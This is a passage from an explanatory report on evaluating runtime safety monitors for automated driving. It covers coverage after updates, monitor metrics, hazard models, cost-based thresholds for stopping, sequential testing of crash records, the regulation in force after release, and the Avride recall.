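The fifth network crashed less than the second without the monitor, but more with it at every level of traffic. On average, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for the second network to 0.174 for the fifth. Estimating the fifth network's rate from the monitor's coverage for the second would have given 0.107, which is 39 percent too low. The crashes that remain are the ones this monitor can't stop, so the fifth network must have caused more of those per kilometre than the second.

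The drop in coverage is large and consistent. The rise in crashes is less certain, because Terrosi and colleagues give no crash counts or confidence intervals, and the 4 percent rise in crashes in normal traffic could easily be chance. The car was also very immature, crashing every two or three kilometres at best without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, and make no claim about how often it happens in real cars.

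Their design also lets the monitor prevent crashes but never cause them. It raised false alarms in 0.4 to 1 percent of simulation steps. At ten steps a second, that is roughly two to six a minute, and on a real street each could mean a sudden stop in front of another driver. (Some may have been correct early warnings, because every alarm more than two seconds before a crash counted as false.)

More recent evidence comes from *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray. A vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images, classified each attempt as a success or failure from one picture. Its classifications did not affect the training, which used only successes that the simulator had confirmed. In one kind of failure, a *hover*, the gripper still holds the cube above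 the tray floor. If the cube is below the tray's rim, the rim can block a low camera's view of the gap under the cube.

Each half of the table covers 10,000 attempts.

| Hovers | Untrained arm | Judged a success | Trained arm | Judged a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the rim | 1,093 | 66 (6%) | 84 | 4 (5%) |
| Below the rim | 499 | 431 (86%) | 91 | 82 (90%) |
| All | 1,592 | 497 (31%) | 175 | 86 (49%) |

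The judge detected each kind of hover about as well as before. Its overall miss rate rose because training had removed most of the hovers that were easy to detect. But the arm also produced far fewer of the hard ones, so undetected hovers fell from 5.0 to 0.9 percent of attempts. In the simulated car, by contrast, failures that the monitor couldn't detect became more common.

About half of the rise in the miss rate also appeared when Guan and colleagues refitted the arm's controller to all its attempts, good and bad, so part of the effect comes from their fitting method. Their controller also uses the same height settings whether or not it lets go of the cube, which may produce low hovers that another robot wouldn't have. They recommend reporting undetected failures both per attempt and as a share of all failures, which is good advice for cars too. The share alone would have made the trained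 arm look more dangerous than the untrained one.

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the learned part calls for a new assessment of the driver and monitor together. This is difficult for a company with frequent updates. The taxi fleet has too few driving-function failures between updates to measure the monitor's coverage on the road. Its operator could instead run each new version through the stored hazards in simulation, collect the failures that remain, and test the monitor on those.

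### Safety gained, hazard remaining and availability lost

A monitor that stopped the taxi at every junction would have excellent coverage, but nobody would ride in it. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that keep benefit and cost apart. Each is an average over a set of test situations:

- *Safety gain* is the safety score with the monitor minus the score without it.
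- *Residual hazard* is the score with perfect perception minus the score with the monitor.
- *Availability cost* is the progress the system makes on its task without the monitor minus its progress with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard that perception errors would cause without a monitor. In the invented update above, the monitor's safety gain fell from 80 prevented crashes to 23, mainly because perception errors would have caused only 40 crashes without it, down from 100. People on the street are exposed to the residual hazard, which fell from 20 crashes to 17.

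The results depend on what the assessor scores. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency braking relied on a neural network to find pedestrians. They ran the simulation 53 times with different image faults, such as smoke, sun flare or missing pixels, and each time a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

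| What the assessor scores | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent moving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside when scored on detector errors, but when scored on collisions it removed half and cut the car's driving time by 80 percent. The car lost so much time because one alarm ended the trip. If false alarms in 6.5 percent of frames were spread evenly, the first would come after about 15 frames of a 220-frame run. A real taxi could drive on after a false alarm, so it would lose less than 80 percent of its driving time. The safety gain is probably too optimistic, because the simulated car stopped instantly. It is also imprecise, because a gain of 0.075 over 53 runs means the monitor prevented only about four of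 eight collisions.

In another of their tests, a false alarm could reduce safety as well as waste time. A drone that has lost its position looks for a safe place to land, and a monitor rejects candidate zones that seem to contain a road or a building. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed 80 percent of the hazard when scored on rejecting dangerous zones, but only about a third when scored on where the drone would end up, because it sometimes rejected the best zone available.

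Later work has added more monitors to compare. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) builds a monitor for driving perception from human-readable rules. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three kinds, which look for departures from the operational design domain, images unlike the training data, and signs that the network itself is failing. They tried this on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They argue for common safety metrics so that engineers can compare the different kinds.

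### From overlooked hazards to accidents

To turn such results into an accident rate, an assessor also needs to know how often hazards arise and what happens when the car misses one. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) modelled both in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*. Their model has eight states, defined by whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, driving fast (more than 15 metres per second) or slowly, and braking or not. The four braking states count as hazardous, because something ahead requires the car to slow down. An accident at high speed counts as serious and one at low speed as minor.

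On entering a hazardous state, the car takes one of two paths:

1. It detects the hazard at once. An accident can then happen only if the *driving policy* fails. This is the software that decides how to respond, and here it includes the safety monitor.
2. It overlooks the hazard, usually for a second or so. It may then detect the hazard late, with less chance of responding well. Some experiments also allow an accident before it detects anything.

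The data on hazards come from recordings of people driving on multi-lane roads with complex intersections, at up to 80 km/h. Popov and colleagues counted a driver as braking when the car slowed at 2 metres per second squared or more. They used the recordings to estimate how often cars pass from each state to every other state. The most common hazard on fast stretches between intersections began 2,870 times, while seven of the 56 possible changes of state never occurred.

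Human driving can show how often a car has to brake, provided that automated cars will meet the same traffic, but not how often an automated car fails to respond. Popov and colleagues therefore tried a range of failure rates and calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving.

| Hazards overlooked | Policy failure rate after timely detection | Accidents while a hazard is overlooked | Probability of a serious accident |
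|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | Ruled out | 0.001 |
| None | 0.00001 | – | 0.012 |
| None | 0.000001 | – | about 0.001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00001 | Possible | 0.018 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.000001 | Possible | 0.006 |

The paper concludes that the driving policy matters far more than perception, and it describes the gap between 0.001 and 0.012 as two orders of magnitude, when it is actually a factor of twelve. The inputs are also different kinds of quantity, one a probability per hazard and the other a rate over time, so choosing different values for either would change the gap.

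A more serious problem is that three of their five sets of experiments assume that no accident can happen while the car is overlooking a hazard. This may understate the importance of perception. Under that assumption, overlooking one hazard in 10,000 gives a serious-accident probability of about 0.0001. When accidents can happen during that time, the same rate of overlooked hazards raises the probability from about 0.001 to 0.006 with the better driving policy. Perception then contributes about fifty times as much to the probability, and more than the policy does.

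The model implies that overlooked hazards very rarely cause accidents. At an illustrative 100 hazards an hour, a car that overlooks one in 1,000 would overlook 910 in 9,100 hours. The model predicts about 0.002 accidents from these, serious and minor together, or about one for every 400,000 overlooked hazards. Many of the hazards are ordinary slowdowns that would pass without harm, but nobody has measured how often an overlooked hazard leads to an accident.

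An earlier version produced a very different result. *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) used drone recordings of German motorways, where a hazard arose about every 18 seconds. It assumed that an accident could happen while the car overlooked a hazard. If the car overlooked one hazard in 10,000, the probability of an accident was almost 2 percent after 9,100 hours. The roads and speeds were also different, so the assumptions about overlooked hazards may not explain the whole difference.

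In the 2022 model, the response to a detected hazard also has to be extremely reliable, because the car would meet about 1.5 million hazards in that time. If the response failed once in a million hazards, the probability of an accident exceeded 80 percent. But the model counts every such failure as an accident, while nearly every overlooked hazard passes without one. Before deciding whether to spend money on perception or on the policy, a company should find out what share of overlooked hazards end in a crash.

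Popov and colleagues think companies could collect such data as they collect near misses. They concede that by the time the data are plentiful, counting accidents directly would give a more precise rate than the model. The model is therefore mainly useful early in design, or before a move to new roads. It can also show where better perception would help most, which in the 2025 experiments was in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving through them.

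### Measuring the benefit on the road

A company with a working monitor can measure its benefit in four main ways.

| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the monitor works but can't brake | False alarms in real traffic, and whether alarms would have come in time | How other drivers react to the braking |
| Replay: a simulator repeats recorded scenes with and without the monitor | Which crashes the monitor would have prevented | Effects that the simulator leaves out |
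| Staged release: some cars get the monitor first | Crashes that the monitor causes, while few people are exposed | A modest benefit, without a very long trial |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether the crash rate changed | Whether the monitor changed it |

Silent running is the safest way to find out how often a monitor would brake unnecessarily. Suppose the taxis run a new monitor silently for a million miles and it raises 500 false alarms. If one sudden stop in 1,000 injured someone in the car behind, braking for those alarms would cause 0.5 injury crashes per million miles. A monitor that prevented 0.6 injury crashes over the same distance would therefore reduce the total by only 0.1. Silent running gives the number of false alarms, but the injury rate per sudden stop has to come from another source. Accidents that the new monitor might have prevented can also still happen while it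 is silent, so the company should keep the existing monitor active during the test.

Replaying the same scene with and without the monitor's braking can show how many crashes the braking prevents. Feeding recorded sensor data to the monitor tests only its alarms. To test the whole response, the simulator has to let the car brake, as Terrosi and colleagues did. To measure the harm from false alarms, it would also have to let the monitor brake the car at every alarm and model the drivers behind.

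A staged release includes those drivers in the test. The comparison is fair only if the cars or days that get the monitor are chosen at random. If the first cars to get it work in quiet suburbs, they will crash less whether or not it works. Even a fair comparison takes years. If the monitor halved the fleet's rate of 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, the cars with and without it would each need to drive about 30 million miles for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The whole fleet would take nearly six years to drive that far. The first months of a staged release are more useful for spotting a monitor that does harm, such as one that doubles the number of rear-end collisions.

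A before-and-after comparison is the cheapest design and the easiest to misread. Suppose the fleet had 15 injury crashes in 10 million miles before the monitor and 8 in the next 10 million. If the underlying risk had not changed, luck alone would produce a fall at least that large about one time in ten. Weather could have a larger effect than luck. The fleet's expected rate was 2.8 crashes per million miles in a wet winter and 1.5 in its usual mix of conditions, so a monitor that did nothing would seem to cut crashes by almost half if switched on in spring. Companies also tend to add a monitor after a bad run of crashes, and a run that was partly bad luck would probably have ended anyway. Comparing crash rates in the same conditions, such as rain or dry nights, removes the effect of the weather but leaves fewer crashes in each comparison.

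## Decide when to slow, stop, restrict or recall

The simplest response is to stop the hypothetical taxi whenever its alarm for degraded sensors sounds in rain. The taxi would give up 6.7 percent of its rainy miles and avoid about 21 percent of the injury crashes expected in rain. Its sensors would have been working on 73 percent of the miles it gave up.

Of the 6.0 injury crashes expected per million rainy miles, about 4.8 happen without an alarm, because taxis with clean sensors also fail sometimes. Even a perfect monitor, which stopped the taxi on exactly the miles with degraded sensors, would avoid only 18 percent of the crashes. The imperfect monitor avoids slightly more, but only because its false alarms also stop taxis with clean sensors. Stopping taxis when there is an alarm therefore can't fix a fleet that is too dangerous in rain generally.

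### Setting a threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the hazard is real. Let M be the cost of a miss, meaning how much more it costs to carry on than to act when the hazard is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, meaning how much more it costs to act than to carry on when there is no hazard. Acting is cheaper on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

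p > F / (F + M)

Suppose the taxi has three miles left to drive, and the company puts the cost of an injury crash at $500,000 and of a lost trip at $30. If the taxi stops, another vehicle may hit it and injure someone. Assume this happens once in 100,000 stops in a parking bay and once in 10,000 on a freeway. The taxi can also slow down for the rest of the trip, which halves the injury risk and costs $5 in delay. All these figures are invented.

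Driving three miles with degraded sensors, at 55 injury crashes per million miles, costs an average of $82.50. Stopping in a bay costs $35, including $5 for the risk of the stop itself, so a miss costs $47.50 more than stopping. With working sensors, driving the three miles costs $7.50, so a false alarm costs $27.50 more than carrying on. The same calculation for the other actions gives the following thresholds.

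| Action, compared with carrying on | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | $36.25 | $1.25 | 3% |
| Stop in a parking bay | $47.50 | $27.50 | 37% |
| Stop on a freeway | $2.50 | $72.50 | 97% |

After one alarm, the probability that the sensors are degraded is 27 percent, so the taxi should slow down but not stop. After two independent alarms, the probability is 87 percent. Stopping in a bay is better than slowing down when the probability is above 70 percent, so the taxi should stop if it can reach a bay. On a freeway, it should keep going slowly until it can leave. With one mile left, it shouldn't stop even if the sensors are certainly degraded, because carrying on would cost $27.50, which is less than the cost of stopping.

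These answers depend heavily on the price assigned to an injury. At $5 million per injury crash, the threshold for stopping in a bay falls from 37 percent to under 1 percent, and a single alarm justifies stopping. A company that refuses to put a price on injuries still implies one when it chooses how sensitive to make the alarm. It would be better to state the price so that a regulator can dispute it.

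### When stopping or slowing is the wrong response

A stopped vehicle can endanger people without hitting them. In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about a pattern of their cars interfering with emergency crews. Cars had blocked ambulances and firefighters, driven into active emergency scenes, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The agency called such scenes neither rare nor extreme, summoned the developers to meetings by the end of the month and warned that it would use its enforcement powers. A taxi that stops in front of a fire station is still a hazard, so its fallback needs to account for where it stops as well as how quickly.

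Slowing down can also be too weak a response. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems in May 2026 because the software could let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, according to AutoSoftToday's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026). Reducing speed is sensible when a detection is uncertain, but the system still has to check whether the car can continue.

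How early a system has to act depends on how fast it can stop. Morozov, Grimstad and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Perspective of Safety, Reliability, and Security of Autonomous Systems*, report on a workshop where 30 specialists compared industries. A ship responds slowly to its controls, so its system must act on long-range forecasts, with little help from equipment outside the ship. Trains also stop slowly, but tracks and signals make the future easier to predict. Warehouse robots can stop almost anywhere and often do when a person comes near, which disrupts the work. This tempts operators to loosen the limit that triggers the stops, so false alarms can lead to practical drift.

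### Withdrawing a condition or a vehicle

The operator has an option that no single taxi has, which is to keep the whole fleet out of the rain.

| Action | Miles given up | Injury crashes avoided, of 15 | Avoided per 100,000 miles given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on every alarm in rain | 33,500 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Withdraw from rain | 500,000 | 3 | 0.6 |

Withdrawing the fleet in rain avoids almost five times as many crashes as acting on the alarms, although the miles flagged by the alarms are more dangerous. Withdrawing lowers the fleet's average from 1.5 to 1.26 injury crashes per million miles. But total harm to the public may rise if passengers instead travel with human drivers who injure more people in the same rain.

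A fleet withdrawn from driving in rain also stops recording rainy miles, so its accident record can't show that a repair worked. The company would have to test the repair in simulation, then return to rain in stages, first with supervisors on board. Before it withdraws the fleet, it should decide what results would justify each stage, because it has less reason to favour a lenient test at that point.

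Some problems affect only one vehicle. If a taxi's alarm sounds on half of its rainy miles, compared with 6.7 percent for the fleet, the most likely cause is that taxi's own equipment. Inspecting one taxi costs little, so the operator can act on fairly weak evidence. The operator needs stronger evidence to ground every taxi, unless the possible harm is severe.

### Checking a growing record

An operator that follows its accident record will want to test it repeatedly, but each test adds another chance of a false finding. Suppose the invented fleet's true rate is 2 injury crashes per million miles, the highest rate the company promised, and the company uses an ordinary test with a 5 percent limit on false findings. If it tests once, after 10 million miles, it has a 3.4 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the rate is above 2. (The chance is below 5 percent because crashes come in whole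 numbers.) If it tests after every 2.5 million miles over the same distance, the chance of at least one false finding is about 9 percent. If it kept testing this way forever, it would be certain to get a false finding eventually.

One remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the planned tests, giving each of four tests 1.25 percent. Another is a *sequential test*, a method that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After k crashes in n million miles, the company calculates the score

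2ᵏ × e^(−2n)

which is the probability of the record at a rate of 4 per million divided by its probability at a rate of 2. Every crash doubles the score, and every mile without one lowers it. If the true rate is 2 or less, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company looks.

| Miles (millions) | Crashes expected at the limit | Act at: ordinary test | Act at: four planned tests | Act at: sequential test |
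|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| 5.0 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 19 |
| 7.5 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 26 |
| 10.0 | 20 | 29 | 32 | 34 |

The sequential test lets the company check the results after every crash, and it needs hardly more crashes than four planned tests. But guarding against false findings makes real problems slower to detect. If the real rate were 4 per million, the ordinary test would detect the problem at the first check 54 percent of the time, while the stricter limit of 12 crashes would detect it only 30 percent of the time. The sequential test would take about 20 weeks on average, and the fleet would have had 16 or 17 injury crashes by then. Near misses and barrier failures should trigger action well before that.

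Testing many groups at once raises the chance of a false finding, just as testing one group many times does. A company that runs one ordinary test in each of 20 cities has up to a 64 percent chance of at least one false finding, even if every city is exactly at the limit. Repeated testing can also produce false reassurance. If a company checks every week whether its record proves a rate below 2, and announces success the first time the record passes, the result may be due to chance.

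How much to allow for chance depends on the action being considered. If a false finding only leads an engineer to spend a few hours reading logs, an ordinary test at every check may be fine. Grounding the fleet requires the stricter test. The few things a taxi must never do, such as driving into a closed freeway lane, require no statistical test.

### Reopening the safety case

When operating data contradict an assumption, the company also has to find out which safety claims relied on it. Suppose the taxi company's safety case allows up to 4 injury crashes per million miles in rain. The company assumed, based on simulation, that the fallback fails in 5.6 percent of the cases where the driving function has failed. There are 216 such cases per million miles, and a quarter of double failures injure someone, so the company would expect 216 × 0.056 × 0.25 = 3.0 injury crashes. The fallback could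 fail in up to 7.4 percent of cases before the total exceeded 4. In the logs it failed in 12 of 108, or 11.1 percent. The company should therefore reopen the claim about the fallback and the claim about injuries in rain, which depends on it.

Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, turn this reasoning into a routine for automated guided vehicles, which carry materials around factories. The hazard in their example is that a vehicle loses its ability to detect obstacles. In outline, the routine works as follows:

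1. Build a fault tree for the hazard, using general failure rates from handbooks.
2. Rank the components by how much more likely the hazard would become if each one had failed. Engineers then adjust the list, for instance by dropping a component whose failure rate they already know well.
3. For each component left, calculate the highest failure rate at which the vehicle would still meet its safety limit.
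4. Write that ceiling into a *safety contract*, which also identifies the parts of the fault tree and the safety argument that depend on it.
5. Compare the ceiling with the failure rate in operation. If the observed rate is higher, reopen those parts.

In the example, the limit for the hazard is 10⁻⁷ and the calculated probability is 7.36 × 10⁻⁸, which leaves 2.64 × 10⁻⁸ to spare. The control system is assumed to fail dangerously 4 × 10⁻¹³ times per hour, and its ceiling is 3.41 × 10⁻¹², about eight and a half times as high. At that ceiling, the control system would use up all the spare probability over a year of 8,760 hours. This is a weakness because each component's ceiling assumes that the others fail at their expected rates. If two components each used 60 percent of the spare probability through separate causes, the vehicle would exceed its limit without breaking either contract. An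 operator should therefore recalculate the whole tree with all the observed rates.

Some ceilings are also too low to check. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the control system fails less often than its ceiling allows would require 100,000 vehicles to run day and night for about a thousand years without a dangerous failure. A single dangerous failure of the control system would be strong evidence against the assumption, but a clean record would be almost no evidence for it. The routine is useful for parts that fail often enough to count, such as a sensor that gets dirty.

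Finding the affected claims can take a long time when a safety case refers to hundreds of documents by name. In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) replace those references with links that software can follow to the designs, hazard analyses and test results. When one of these changes, the software finds and re-evaluates the claims that depend on it. It can also use a theorem prover to recheck the logic. Wei and colleagues apply the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle and describe a prototype that re-evaluates the case using operational data.

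They note that a proof about a model is not enough unless someone also shows that the real vehicle behaves like the model, which is one purpose of monitoring. Automatic links make engineers less likely to overlook an affected claim, but only if someone recorded the dependence. The links would not help with a hazard that the safety case never mentioned.

### What the law requires after release

The United Nations rules are not yet binding law. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum voted for them on 24 June 2026. One of the two texts is a regulation for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, including Japan and the members of the EU. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July. The regulation will count as adopted and enter into force unless more than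 a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and a country that objects or opts out in time won't have to apply it.

A manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events to the authorities, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The UN regulation also requires audits of the manufacturer's safety management throughout the system's life (UN News, 2026). Guidance partly determines how serious an event must be to count as significant. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a draft from May with reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences, but the guidance creates no new obligations. Countries could adopt different reporting practices under the same regulation, which would make their records hard to combine.

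The second UN text is a template for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, and has no force in a country until that country incorporates it into national rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each of these countries is expected to begin incorporating some or all of it, or to give written notice of why it can't.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already applies and requires manufacturers to report on safety in service. Inside Global Tech expected the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval system soon after the vote.

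Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in making continued safety a condition of authorisation. A company must take responsibility for how an authorised vehicle drives, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the vehicle no longer meets the standard. The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

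The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving as of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. Federal oversight relies on crash reports and on the law about safety defects. Once a manufacturer determines that its product has a safety defect, it must file a recall report and provide a remedy. For 21 percent of vehicle recalls from 2021 to 2025, the final remedy took more than two months to become available, according to figures in NHTSA's *2025 Annual Recalls Report* (2026). Those figures exclude equipment recalls, the category NHTSA used for Waymo's flooding recall. A robotaxi company can often fix its fleet more quickly, by installing new software on every vehicle within days or weeks.

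A recall usually leaves the cars on the road while the company fixes them. California can take them off the road, because a company needs the state's permission to operate there. It did this with Cruise in 2023 and with Waymo on freeways in 2026. When the hazard is clear but the remedy is uncertain, restricting the cars on one type of road seems a better first step than a recall alone, and it is much less drastic than suspending a whole fleet.

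### The Avride recall

Avride runs automated cars in Texas, some of them on Uber's ride-hailing service. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. A supervisor was in the driver's seat in every crash. Investigators watched videos of the crashes and found that the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to respond to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked the lane. NHTSA thought the cars might be too assertive and not competent enough at these tasks.

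The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), contains Avride's account of what happened next. Together with the agency's opening document, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2025 | Avride begins carrying passengers in Dallas |
| 5 January to 26 March 2026 | It releases three updates that restrict lane changes and other sideways movements |
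| 27 April | The last of the three has reached every affected car |
| 6 May | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 26 June | NHTSA asks Avride for more information |
| 7 August | Avride replies |
| 13 August | Avride's safety team identifies the fault, and its safety board decides to report it |
| 19 August | Avride files a recall of 223 driving systems |

Avride completed the main repair nine days before the investigation began and almost four months before the recall. The recall therefore did little to repair the cars, but it put the fault on the public record. It also added a warning to the supervisor of a possible collision during a sideways movement. Avride had installed that update on 60 percent of the fleet by 8 August and planned to finish by the end of the month.

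Avride said the software could make a wrong sideways movement "with high confidence" and leave the supervisor too little time to take over. A monitor that looked for low confidence would have missed this fault, and the supervisor was a weak safeguard against it. For its reply to NHTSA, the company reviewed the crashes together with its disengagements and near misses. This is the right combination of evidence, but according to Avride's chronology, the review began only after the agency's June request. It would have been more useful in January, when the company was already restricting lane changes.

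The recall covers only the sideways movements, not the failures to respond to slow vehicles or stationary objects ahead, which NHTSA was also investigating. The documents also differ on details that matter for judging the repair. NHTSA counted 16 crashes when it opened the investigation, while Avride wrote that the agency had cited 21 incidents. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026) describes the affected software as anything older than the first January update, but Avride credits all three updates with the repair. If the first update was enough, lane-change crashes of this kind should have stopped once the cars had it. To check, an assessor would need the software version and the type of error for each crash.

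The Machine Record reports Avride's statement that its incidents have steadily declined relative to its mileage. It also lists another Avride crash in Austin in May, after the repair, that damaged property but injured nobody. One more crash can't disprove the decline, and the opening document doesn't give the mileage needed to confirm it.

NHTSA requires Avride to file eight quarterly reports on the recall, followed by three annual ones. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy, which is useful when millions of owners have to visit a garage. Avride owns all 223 systems and updates them itself, so the figure will soon be 100 percent, but it does not measure whether the cars still swerve into other lanes. NHTSA can investigate that separately, as it did in November 2026 when it began to examine Waymo's school-bus recall (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo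 robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). For software recalls, it would be better to require companies from the start to report the rate of the dangerous behaviour before and after the update.
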